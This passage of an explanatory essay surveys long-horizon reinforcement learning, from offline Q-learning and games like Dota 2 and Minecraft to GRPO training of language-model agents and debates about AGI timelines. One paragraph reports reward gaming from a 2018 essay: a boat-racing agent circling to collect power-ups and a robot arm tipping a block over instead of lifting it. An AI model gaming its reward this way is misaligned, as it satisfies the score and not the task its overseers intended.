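| The same method with 25- or 50-step returns | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Imitation, one level | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation, two levels | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |

The methods in the first two rows use the same network and objective and differ only in the length of the returns, so the gap between them on the puzzles is strong evidence that the value horizon was limiting performance there. On the cubes, longer returns alone did not help, but the two-level policy did. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered all of them. More data sometimes made results worse. SHARSA scored 36% on the cubes with 100 million steps and 21% with a billion.

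Sceptics about near-term AGI count hierarchical planning among the unsolved problems of AI research, although Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published feudal reinforcement learning in 1992 and researchers have proposed many variants since. People plan on many levels at once. Opening a second shop includes finding premises, which includes negotiating a lease, which includes finding out what the last tenant paid. If the rent is too high, the owner may reconsider the street, the town or whether to open a second shop at all. A large part of the skill is deciding what the levels are and when to abandon a subgoal for the sake of the one above it.

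SHARSA does little of this. It has two levels, and the researchers set the spacing of the subgoals at 50 steps for the cubes and the maze and 25 for the puzzles. The data also consisted of sensible pieces of behaviour, such as picking up a cube and putting it down, so it already contained every piece of a solution. Someone starting a new business or proving Fermat's last theorem would first have to work out what the pieces were.

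Park accepts much of this in his essay, writing that current ways of shortening the horizon help only "by a constant factor". Fifty-step returns reduce 1,000 backups to 20, but a million only to 20,000. A hierarchy that could add levels as needed would do much better, because each new level would divide the number again. With a factor of 50 per level, three levels would reduce a million steps to eight top-level choices. Park asks for a simple method of this kind and says that either it doesn't exist yet or nobody has tested it hard enough.

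The sceptics go further than Park when they infer that AGI is unlikely within a decade. They regard hierarchical planning as a problem in basic science and argue that nobody can predict when such problems will be solved. But a solution nobody can predict could also come soon. Their inference also assumes that the solution must come from a new learning algorithm. Park mentions chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as a good example of a simple recursive structure from another field.

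### What the remedies have achieved since

Park and colleagues' results are also the best reply to the pessimistic view. If the horizon causes the failure and researchers can shorten it, then long tasks require better methods but don't show a limit of reinforcement learning itself. Researchers have since pursued several such methods.

*Transitive RL* uses divide and conquer, estimating the distance between two far-apart situations by combining estimates for the two halves of the journey. Repeated doubling covers about 1,000 steps in ten rounds and a million in twenty, so in principle the method escapes the constant factor. It often did better than earlier methods on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps. However, it requires the task to be described as reaching a particular state, which suits solving a maze but not maximising a shop's profit.

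*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps ordinary backups and adds a check on them. Suppose a shop in the records earned 5,000 pounds over 50 days and ended in a situation worth 10,000. Acting as well as possible from the first day must be worth at least 15,000, so the method penalises any lower estimate. The record of a badly run shop does no harm because it only sets a low minimum, but a lucky record can set the minimum too high, since the rule holds for average results and not for every record. The resulting bias doesn't grow with the horizon, and in tests with chance events the method did at least as well as one-step learning.

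Other researchers let the program choose the length of the return. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) has it pick both a subgoal and the number of steps to reach it, and reports better results than fixed-length methods across 50 OGBench tasks. At each recorded action, Xu and colleagues' program compares the action's estimated value with that of the best of several alternatives that resemble the recorded behaviour. If the recorded action is at least as good, the return continues through it. Otherwise the return stops there and uses an estimate. This is meant to avoid the long chain of backups without copying mistakes in the recorded behaviour.

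In a version of the lock with up to 4,096 states, this method had smaller errors than one-step or 64-step learning. The one-step error rose about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states, while 64-step learning failed whenever the records contained any wrong actions. On six OGBench configurations, Xu and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for the best method with fixed-length returns and 62% for *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*. A variant that chooses several movements at a time reached 81%.

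The new method stopped after a single step in 77% of cases and never went beyond six. This barely shortens the chain of backups, so the gain must come largely from choosing the right places to take more steps. The final scores were also measured after a million steps of fresh practice. With the records alone, the method's average score was 40%. On a giant maze for a four-legged robot, it scored 1% before practice and 87% after. On the giant humanoid maze, it scored only 28% even after practice. The scores before practice are more relevant to work where fresh experience takes years.

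Xu and colleagues' longest test used OCBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that Park and Levine (2026) designed in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* to resemble human demonstrations. On eight of these tasks, the variant with grouped movements averaged 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step returns and 46% for 200-step returns, although each result comes from a single training run. Episodes lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps, or 20 to 100 seconds at 50 steps a second. Because the program chose 25 movements at a time, it made at most 200 decisions per episode.

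These experiments show real progress on tasks with many decisions, but those tasks had plentiful data and short delays. Park and Levine's simulator can produce up to 200,000 steps a second on a single chip, or a billion in under an hour and a half. A real shop that made one decision a day would need 2.7 million years to make a billion, and a chain of 10,000 shops that pooled its records would need about 270 years. A learner that already knew a good deal about shops would need far less data, but no one has yet shown how much less.

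## What reinforcement learning achieved on long games and robot tasks

Programs trained mainly by trial and error have beaten world champions at a game that takes nearly 20,000 decisions, so a large number of decisions doesn't by itself make reinforcement learning fail. But nearly all of these programs practised in simulators, in one case for tens of thousands of years of game time, and most had other help that a person running a business would not get.

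### What researchers believed in 2018

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, gave the pessimistic view in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). Whenever people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

His first complaint was that reinforcement learning needed too much practice. Rainbow, a 2017 version of Q-learning, needed about 18 million frames to match the human benchmark on the median Atari game. That is 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, while most people pick up these games within minutes. A 2015 predecessor still had not matched the benchmark after 200 million frames.

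Programs also learned to earn rewards without doing the intended task. In a boat-racing game, a program that earned points for collecting power-ups learned to keep collecting them instead of finishing the race. A robot arm rewarded for raising the bottom face of a block learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Results also depended heavily on chance. When Irpan trained a program to balance a simulated pendulum, three of ten runs failed, although the only difference between the ten runs was their random seeds.

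Irpan then looked for what the successes had in common. The programs could usually generate almost unlimited experience, and researchers had often simplified the problem. Several programs learned by playing against copies of themselves. The reward either was hard to cheat, such as winning a game, or came soon and often. Outside research, he found only two uses, both at Google: saving power in data centres and designing neural networks automatically.

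He expected the methods to improve. He thought it plausible that reinforcement learning would be used only as a last step, on a program that had already learned most of what it needed by other means.

### Atari games with distant rewards

*Montezuma's Revenge* was the standard example of an Atari game that these programs couldn't play. The player explores an underground temple and scores nothing before reaching the first key, which takes around a hundred decisions to climb ladders, use a rope and get past a rolling skull. DeepMind's 2015 program beat people at many other Atari games but scored zero on this one because, like the random player at the 20-choice lock, it had no success to learn from.

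Researchers at Uber overcame this in 2019 with a program called Go-Explore. It kept a list of the places it had reached, with a saved copy of the game for each. It loaded one of the copies, played at random from there and added any new places to the list, so it never had to repeat a long series of correct moves by luck. A policy then learned to imitate the best runs, so it could play from the start without loading a saved copy. Its average score passed 40,000 points, several times the usual human benchmark.

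Go-Explore used billions of game frames and relied on restoring exact saved states of the game, which isn't possible with real-world decisions such as signing a lease. A later version didn't need saved states because it learned to play its way back to a promising place before exploring further.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection. It rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations and adjusted its discount factor during training. The collection includes a skiing game in which the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run. One milestone in a survey of AI researchers was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. AI Impacts' *Atari early* (2020) compared results like Agent57's with this milestone and concluded that it came sooner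 than forecast.

Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play, to beat the benchmark on the game it took longest to learn. Two years later, another DeepMind program beat the benchmark on all 57 games with 390 million frames each, or 75 days of play. This 200-fold reduction suggests fast progress, although the newer program still needed far more practice than a person does.

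### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five is the strongest single case against the claim that progress has been slow. It played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. When Irpan wrote his essay, OpenAI's program could play only the early part of the game, one against one, with a single character. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, playing as a full team of five, beat the world champions in April 2019.

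A match lasts about 40 minutes on average. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), 16 steps cover 2.1 seconds of game time, so an average match takes about 18,000 steps. The developers set the discount factor to

γ = 1 − 1/6300 ≈ 0.99984

which makes the program look about 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes, ahead. A win at the end of an average match therefore still has about 5% of its weight at the first move. With a factor of 0.999, which users of Q-learning rarely exceed, its weight would be about a hundred-millionth.

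OpenAI Five earned rewards for gathering resources, killing opponents and destroying towers as well as for winning, so it could learn before a game ended. Its memory was trained on stretches of only 16 steps at a time, and the policy learned about the later effects of its choices through a critic's estimates of future reward. OpenAI Five used a policy-gradient method with constant fresh experience, so its success doesn't contradict Park's finding that Q-learning from a fixed dataset failed on long tasks.

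According to lecture notes by Kim (2020), *Deep learning state of the art 2020 (MIT Deep Learning Series)*, OpenAI's program played about 45,000 years of games against itself within ten months. That is roughly 590 million matches of average length. OpenAI used thousands of graphics processors, and about every two weeks its engineers changed the program or the game and carried over what the program had already learned.

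Irpan had warned that agents trained against each other often did badly against unfamiliar opponents. After its victory, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to beat copies of itself. Still, it chose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and it received the state of the game as numbers instead of reading the screen.

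AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and the resulting policy already ranked above 84% of human players. It then used reinforcement learning to improve against a league of other versions of itself, some of them trained only to find its weaknesses, and in 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of human players. In an earlier version of the league, each agent played for up to 200 years of game time.

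AlphaStar is the exception to Irpan's rule that rewards should come soon and often. Its main reward was the win or loss at the end of a game, after thousands of decisions, and DeepMind didn't discount it. A smaller reward encouraged it to follow the opening strategies of human players. A version trained without human games was much weaker. Imitating human players let the program win some of its games, so a single result at the end was enough to learn from.

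### Minecraft and Craftax

In *Minecraft*, a player who wants a diamond must cut wood, make better and better tools and then dig deep underground. This takes people about 20 minutes, which is 24,000 actions at 20 a second. There is no opponent, so a program can't improve by playing against itself.

In 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) trained a network to imitate people playing Minecraft in 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play while it recorded their keys, and trained a second network on those recordings to infer the keys pressed in the online videos. OpenAI then trained the first network further with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting network made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A network that started with random weights earned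 almost no reward from the same reinforcement learning.

In 2023, DeepMind's DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human recordings. It learned to predict how the game would respond and trained its policy largely on imagined continuations, so it learned more from each real step. It collected diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. The researchers gave it a reward for each of 12 milestones and made blocks quicker to break. In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned a simulator of the game from about 2,500 hours of recordings and practised only inside it. In the real game, it found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. The rate is low, but the result matters because many kinds of work have records and no simulator.

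Craftax, a newer test, combines *Minecraft*'s tool-making with dungeons like those in the older computer game *NetHack*. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) raised the best published score from 20.6% to 54.0%. They used a simple actor–critic method from 2016 and chose the network size by extrapolating from smaller runs. The discount factor was 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1,000 steps. Training took 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the previous record, because they aimed to use computation efficiently rather than data.

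An early reward can interfere with earning a later one, as happened in Craftax. A player must defeat at least eight enemies on a level to open the door to the next, except on the first level, where the door is already open. The program first learned to fight. Then it found the open door, which earned a larger reward, and stopped fighting, although it would need to fight on every level below. It improved again with more training, but for a while a smaller network did better than a larger one.

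### Robots and the return to imitation

Robots can't practise for 45,000 years. By 2024, robot learning had moved towards imitation, and Irpan (2024) attributed this to imitation being easier to work with and making better use of computation.

More recent work trains robots by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. In November 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence reported results for π*0.6, a network that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. It first learned from human demonstrations. The robots then attempted tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. People took over by remote control to correct some mistakes, and recorded which attempts succeeded. From these results, a critic learned to estimate how far each moment was from success, and π*0.6 learned to favour actions that brought success closer.

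On the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failures. It took hundreds of attempts per task rather than millions. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, but each drink was a separate task lasting a few minutes, so its result taught the robot nothing about decisions made hours before. Even a short attempt can involve thousands of motor commands, and the robot had to recover from spills and slips without practising in a simulator.

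### Why a long game can be easy

Neither the length of a game nor the delay of its rewards predicts very well whether these programs can learn it. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a better predictor. Their effective horizon is roughly how far ahead a program must search before random play reveals the right action. They define it with a simple procedure:

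1. From the current situation, try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random to the end of the game. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Adopt the first action of the best sequence, move on to the next situation and start again.

With T decisions in a game and A possible actions at each, the procedure takes

T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × Aᴴ steps, where H = k + log_A m

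The effective horizon, H, is the smallest value that any choice of k and m can produce while still giving at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In the worst case, a program has to try about half of all possible action sequences, which takes about T × Aᵀ/2 steps. The exponent is therefore the full length of the game, T, in the worst case, but only H in this procedure.

For the 20-choice lock, H is about 20, because random play reveals almost nothing. The shop with 365 either-or choices, each worth 10 pounds more or less, is much easier. To judge the first choice, the procedure makes it one way, fills in the remaining 364 at random and notes the total, then does the same for the other way. The good choice comes out 20 pounds ahead on average. About 1,000 years of play for each option is enough to get this and all the later choices right with even odds. That gives an effective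 horizon of

H = 1 + log₂ 1,000 ≈ 11

even though the only feedback comes at the end of the year. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point with a game in which every good action earns a reward. Moving all the rewards to the end leaves the effective horizon unchanged.

An effective horizon of 11 makes the shop easy for a computer with a simulator, but an owner without one would need 730,000 years. That is 365 choices with two options each, at 1,000 years per option. The policy gradient in the earlier calculation was faster but still needed centuries.

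To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues took 155 environments from standard collections, including 67 based on Atari games, and computed every situation that could arise in each. In about two-thirds of them, a player could act perfectly by always choosing the action that works out best if all later play is random. PPO, the policy-gradient method behind OpenAI Five, found a perfect policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property and in 15 of the 51 without it. For the cases PPO solved, the rank correlation between the steps it needed and the steps predicted from the effective horizon was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

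In the first 50 steps of *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO solved it in under 1.5 million steps, although the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps. The finding also explains why a standard search method with access to the game itself easily beat the deep Q-network at Atari, as Irpan noted in 2018. If random play gives that much information about which actions are good, a program can do well without learning much.

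To list every situation, Laidlaw and colleagues had to shorten the games to between 10 and 200 steps, and the games had no chance events. They couldn't calculate the effective horizon of full-length games, but they ran the procedure on seven Atari games, and it did better than at least one of the two deep-learning methods in five of them. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extended the analysis to games with chance events.

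If most benchmarks are short by this measure, then success on them exaggerates what the methods can do. *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced 43 environments with much longer effective horizons. The environments are otherwise easy, with short episodes, few possible situations, no randomness, and rewards for partial progress. PPO found the best policy in only 8 of them, and a deep version of Q-learning in 12. These methods can fail even on short tasks with plenty of feedback, if the actions that look good under random play are the wrong ones.

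Ajeya Cotra's effective horizon length is different from Laidlaw's effective horizon. It is the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to a model helped, and *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* treats it as a multiplier in estimates of training compute. The shop's horizon is only 11 steps by Laidlaw's definition but could be a year or more by Cotra's.

### What paid work lacks

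Programs have won long games, which could mean that long tasks are no special obstacle, or that the programs won because they had advantages that a long project in a company lacks. The conditions of each result help to decide which is right. Some figures are rounded, and practice time is measured in game time.

| Program | Decisions per attempt | Longest wait for the result | Practice | Main help |
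|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | up to 27,000 | half an hour | up to 42 years per game | none specific to a game |
| OpenAI Five | 18,000 | 40 minutes | 45,000 years | rewards for partial progress |
| AlphaStar | thousands | length of a match | up to 200 years per agent (early version) | 971,000 human games |
| DreamerV3 | up to 36,000 | half an hour | 58 days | rewards for 12 milestones |
| Dreamer 4 | up to 72,000 | one hour | none in the real game | 2,500 hours of recordings |
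| π*0.6 | thousands of motor commands | minutes | hundreds of attempts | demonstrations and corrections |

The first reading is right that few jobs involve as many decisions as OpenAI Five handled, which was 18,000, each depending on the last. It is also right that programs can do without most kinds of help, taken one at a time. DreamerV3 had no human recordings, AlphaStar learned mainly from the final result, and Agent57 couldn't return to saved positions.

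Every program in the table got the result of an attempt within about an hour of game time, so the table offers almost no evidence about learning from results that take months. A real business also couldn't supply as much practice as OpenAI Five had. The best evidence that a program can learn without that much practice comes from π*0.6, which started from human demonstrations, but its tasks took only minutes.

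A good starting policy may help more than any amount of random practice. Laidlaw and colleagues took the procedure that defines the effective horizon and replaced its random play with a policy trained on human data or on a similar task. Across 82 environments, the new effective horizons predicted the change in training time far better than the other formulas they tried. In the shop example, a policy that already makes most of the either-or choices well would add less noise to the yearly total than random play would.

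Irpan's forecasts show that criticism of slow progress can be fair even if the conclusion about AGI doesn't follow. He defines AGI much as Newman does, as AI that can do at least 95% of economically valuable work. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020), he wrote that deep reinforcement learning had improved a little faster than he expected, and learning from unlabelled data much faster. He moved his date for a 10% chance of AGI from 2045 to 2035, and in 2024 he moved it again, to 2028. His date for a 50% chance moved from 2050 to 2045 and stayed there. He changed his mind mostly because of the success of larger models that learned by predicting text. He admitted that these years came from gut feeling, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the dates.

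He still judged learning by self-play harshly in 2024. He wrote that it had worked only in game-like settings with at most a few hundred entities, a true measure of success that was neither too easy nor too hard to achieve, and a simulator that was easy to reset and ran faster than real time. If any of these was missing, it "sputtered and died". But he thought something like self-play might soon work for language models, with text as the actions and another model's judgment as the reward. Programming meets several of his conditions, including the easy reset, but opening a second shop meets hardly any.

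## The case that language models with reinforcement learning are enough

A language model starts from a policy copied from a vast number of people, whereas OpenAI Five started from random play. Optimists think this head start makes long projects feasible. In their view, developers can improve the policy with reinforcement learning on short tasks whose results a program can check, and the skills will carry over to longer tasks. Ordinary software would help the model keep track of work that no longer fits in its input. AGI would then need more training tasks, including longer and more varied ones, but no new kind of learning algorithm.

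### Sensible first guesses

A program that tries the 20-choice lock at random succeeds about once in a million tries. A language model does far better on many tasks before anyone has trained it on them, so reinforcement learning has successes to learn from at the start. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two common tests. In WebShop, the model has to search a simulated shopping site and buy a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, it types commands to do household chores, such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. Without training on either test, the model completed 7.8% of the WebShop tasks and 14.8% of the ALFWorld tasks. If all the tasks in each test were equally hard, eight attempts at one task would include at least one success about 48% of the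 time in WebShop and 72% in ALFWorld.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes how developers in 2022 and 2023 mainly used reinforcement learning to make a model's answers fit people's preferences, which a second model had learned to predict. For maths and programming, they then found they could drop the second model and check the result directly, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, rewarding it for correct final answers. R1 learned to reason at length, writing about 23,000 tokens on average for a hard competition problem. If each token counts as a decision, that is more than the 18,000 steps of an average Dota 2 match, and the only reward comes at the end.

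### One training step with eight attempts

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a standard method for training language models. In one step, the model makes, say, eight attempts at the same maths problem. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program then checks the final answers and gives a reward of 1 to the two correct attempts and 0 to the other six. The average reward is 0.25, and each attempt's advantage is its own reward minus that average:

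- correct attempts: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- wrong attempts: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Tan and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, here 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58.

The training program then makes every token of a correct attempt more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If a correct attempt is 600 tokens long and includes an 80-token mistake that the model later corrected, those 80 tokens get the same +0.75 as the rest. This is the policy gradient from the shop example, with the group's average as the baseline b. Because the baseline comes from the other attempts, GRPO doesn't need a critic, which for a language model would be a second network about as large as the first.

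If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that researchers often measure a problem's difficulty by how often the starting model solves it, so the paper's definition of "hard" depends on the model.

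### Why this becomes crude at 100 turns

In each turn, an agent's model writes text and perhaps uses a tool, and the environment responds. Zhang cites a set-up for fixing software in which a run averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then fails the task, GRPO applies the same penalty to that call and to the dozens of correct actions after it.

Suppose a task takes 100 turns and only turn 3 matters, when the agent chooses between two software libraries with equal probability. It succeeds in 40% of attempts with the right library and 10% with the wrong one, so its overall success rate is 25%. The right choice therefore raises the chance of success by 0.15 relative to the average, the wrong one lowers it by 0.15, and the other 99 turns have no effect. But GRPO gives +0.75 to all 100 turns of a successful attempt and −0.25 to all 100 turns of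 a failed one. The resulting changes for the 99 irrelevant turns cancel out only over many attempts.

Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn problem. The ratio may be better in practice because the model learns from similar turns together. But Zhang reports experiments in which agents trained with one reward per attempt began repeating themselves, apparently because the signal was too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

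### Giving credit to single steps

One remedy is to work out which steps helped. HCAPO, a method from Tan and colleagues, does this after a successful attempt by adding the outcome to the model's input and measuring the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. An action that becomes more likely once the outcome is known probably contributed to it.

Suppose an agent in WebShop searches for a blue shirt, reads the returns policy and then buys a suitable shirt. Given the outcome, the model might score the three actions 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. Dividing each score by the average of 0.7 gives ratios of about 1.3, 0.4 and 1.3. HCAPO multiplies the attempt's reward by these ratios, compares the results with the group's, and adds a correction to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In a successful attempt, it sets any negative correction to zero, so reading the returns policy keeps its ordinary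 credit while the other two actions can gain more. The model only has to score text it has already written, which takes about 8% of the training time.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 7.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 66.1% | 77.6% |
| GiGPO, an earlier step-credit method | 72.8% | 90.8% |
| HCAPO | 73.8% | 91.4% |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. HCAPO, which gives credit to steps by looking back from the outcome, adds another 7.7 percentage points in WebShop and 13.8 in ALFWorld. But it beats GiGPO, which compares the actions that different attempts took in the same situation, by a point or less, which is within the variation between training runs. The results are therefore better evidence for giving credit to individual steps than for doing so by looking back from the outcome.

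HCAPO also can't identify the wrong tool call at turn 3 when the attempt fails. A failed attempt has a reward of zero, which stays zero whatever ratio it is multiplied by, so the method can't separate the mistake from the correct actions around it. These tasks are also short. GRPO-trained agents took about eight steps per WebShop task and HCAPO-trained agents about six, while Zhang puts the range for agents at 10 to more than 100 turns.

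Work outside a simulator is also harder because, as Zhang proves, text records alone may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a salesperson offers a discount to the half of customers who sound hesitant, and every customer buys. The written record contains the offers and the sales but not the customers' tone of voice. The discount may have helped, because the hesitant customers would have left without it. Or discounts may do harm, because the hesitant customers would have bought anyway and the others would have found a discount suspicious and left. The record is the same in both cases. A reliable way to find out is to return to the same situation and try the other action, which is easy in WebShop but not in a real shop.

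### Chaining short problems into long ones

Another remedy is to begin with tasks short enough for the model to succeed and gradually lengthen them. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) does this by linking existing school maths problems, so that the answer to one determines a number in the next. In the paper's example, the first problem is to work out what a babysitter earned in 50 minutes. Ten times that answer is the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the answer to the second is the number of pages in a letter in the third. The reward depends only on the last answer.

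Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps at each length. For comparison, they used the same amount of computation to train on single problems only and on chains of five only.

| Problems in the test chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Trained on gradually longer chains |
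|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

Training on single problems barely helped the model with longer chains of problems. This counts against the optimists' simplest claim, that skill at short tasks carries over to long ones by itself. Training directly on chains of five problems made the model worse at them, because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. Only gradually lengthening the chains helped throughout, and it also improved the model's performance on chains of eight, which it had never seen in training.

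Motwani and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a program starts with a 50% chance of solving each problem in a chain of ten. If it trains on the full chain from the start, it succeeds in one attempt out of 1,024. If it has already learned to solve the first nine problems in 90% of attempts, it solves all ten in 45%. In their analysis, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain when the program trains on the full chain from the start, but only in proportion to the length when it trains on gradually longer chains. This assumes that the program has a fair chance of solving each new problem once it gets there.

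Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems raised it only to 6.9%. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although accuracy on geometry fell slightly. The model was small and started from a low base, and it could usually solve each training problem when given separately. The results show that a model can learn to combine steps it can already do, in a setting where nothing happens between steps.

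*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Training starts near the end of a recorded successful attempt, where only one or two actions remain. Once the agent reliably finishes from there, the starting point moves earlier, and this repeats until the agent can do the whole task.

The method also splits each attempt in two and scores the first part by how often continuations from it succeed. If three out of four continuations from one halfway point succeed, but only one out of four from another, the actions leading to the first point get a credit of +0.25 and those leading to the second get −0.25. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, this method reached 82.6% in WebShop and 96.1% in ALFWorld. It needs a successful recording of every training task and a simulator that can restart from the middle of that recording. Companies have many records of successful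 projects, but they can't return to week 30 of a project and try four different ways of finishing it.

### Working past the input limit

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. At about 2,000 tokens a turn, as in the software set-up, a project of 1,000 turns produces about 2 million tokens. If the limit is 200,000 tokens, the agent can't read its full history at once after about 100 turns.

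Context compaction is the usual way around this. When the input is nearly full, the model writes a summary of the work so far, and the software around it starts a new input with the summary at the top. With summaries of 5,000 tokens, the project would need about ten compactions. The agent can also keep notes in files to reread later, and in a software project it can recover much of the history by opening the code or running the tests again. Chen and colleagues find that this surrounding software often limits how long a task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks with better software. So optimists can expect some progress even without better models.

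Each summary may leave out something important. If a summary keeps a given detail 95% of the time, the detail survives ten summaries in a row about 60% of the time. The bakery's reason for rejecting the cheapest flour is easy to lose this way. In principle, reinforcement learning can train a model to write better summaries, because the tokens in a summary get credit when the project succeeds, like any other tokens the model writes. But if an omission at turn 90 causes a failure at turn 700, training has to trace the failure back 610 turns, which is the credit-assignment problem again.

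### Can training reach tasks the model never completes?

All of this depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally. In *A Bear Case*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning on language models "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He wrote that real agency requires staying on target even after a task has become very complicated to express in the patterns the model has memorised, and he thought models had hardly improved at this since GPT-3.5. He still guessed that AGI was only 5 to 15 years away, because he thought few new ideas were missing.

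In the discussion below the post, one participant suggested that training on theorems that take months to prove would teach a model which intermediate results are worth pursuing. Ruthenis replied that the model must first produce such a proof to learn from it, and a model that is bad at choosing intermediate results almost never will. In his example, the model needs a million attempts of a million tokens each to get one success. With GRPO, that would mean 125,000 groups of eight attempts, and the model would learn from only one group.

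Some theoretical work supports his view that this kind of training mainly brings out abilities a model already has. *Consistency Is Not Always Correct* (2025) treats reasoning as a walk through a branching tree, where some steps are likely and others rare. In this simplified setting, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes common solutions more common and causes the model to lose some correct but rare ones. Researchers have seen something similar in experiments, where the original model catches up with the trained one if both get enough tries at each problem.

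A defender of gradual training guessed that companies would double both the number and the average length of their training problems every six months. At that rate, the average problem would grow from one hour to a working month in a little under four years. Another participant noted that even a model with only 70 million parameters begins to find correct answers to competition maths problems when given 10,000 tries. If a model can sometimes find answers that seem far beyond it, training on steadily harder questions could improve it greatly. A third argument was that training in many different environments would produce a general skill at long tasks, because habits such as checking one's work are useful in all of them.

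Ruthenis expected that gradually lengthening the horizon would eventually stop working. He thought that models represent a problem by combining patterns they have learned, and that very complicated tasks require a different kind of representation, which sampling would never find. At best, he expected each extension of the horizon to require far more computation. Experiments that measure how much computation training takes as the horizon grows could test whether it does.

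Motwani and colleagues most directly tested the claim that training can't add abilities. They gave the models 128 tries at chains of six, seven and eight problems, all longer than any in training. The model trained on single problems did barely better than the original model. The one trained on gradually longer chains did clearly better than both, so its training did more than make solutions the original model could already find easily more common. This supports the reply to Ruthenis for long tasks made of familiar steps. It doesn't settle the dispute about proofs that need an unfamiliar idea, since each problem in the chains was easy.

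Later results in mathematics favour the optimists more strongly. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, by the end of 2025. But he doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and wrote that if it did, his other predictions might be invalid too. AI systems' scores on FrontierMath have since risen a great deal, beyond what models could solve in early 2025. However, we can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning and how much from better starting models, and mathematics has answers that a program can check.

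Another sceptic in the discussion expected language models to manage projects that a capable stranger could take over at any moment after a short look at the notes, but not those where a worker needs months to learn how a particular company or system fits together. An agent is in the stranger's position every time its context is compacted, because it has to continue from a summary. Ruthenis added that even in the easier projects, someone has to know what to write down. Others thought the easier projects might be enough to speed up AI research considerably, as METR later found at Anthropic. If the sceptic is right about the harder projects, better summaries won't be enough, and the agent will have to learn while it works.

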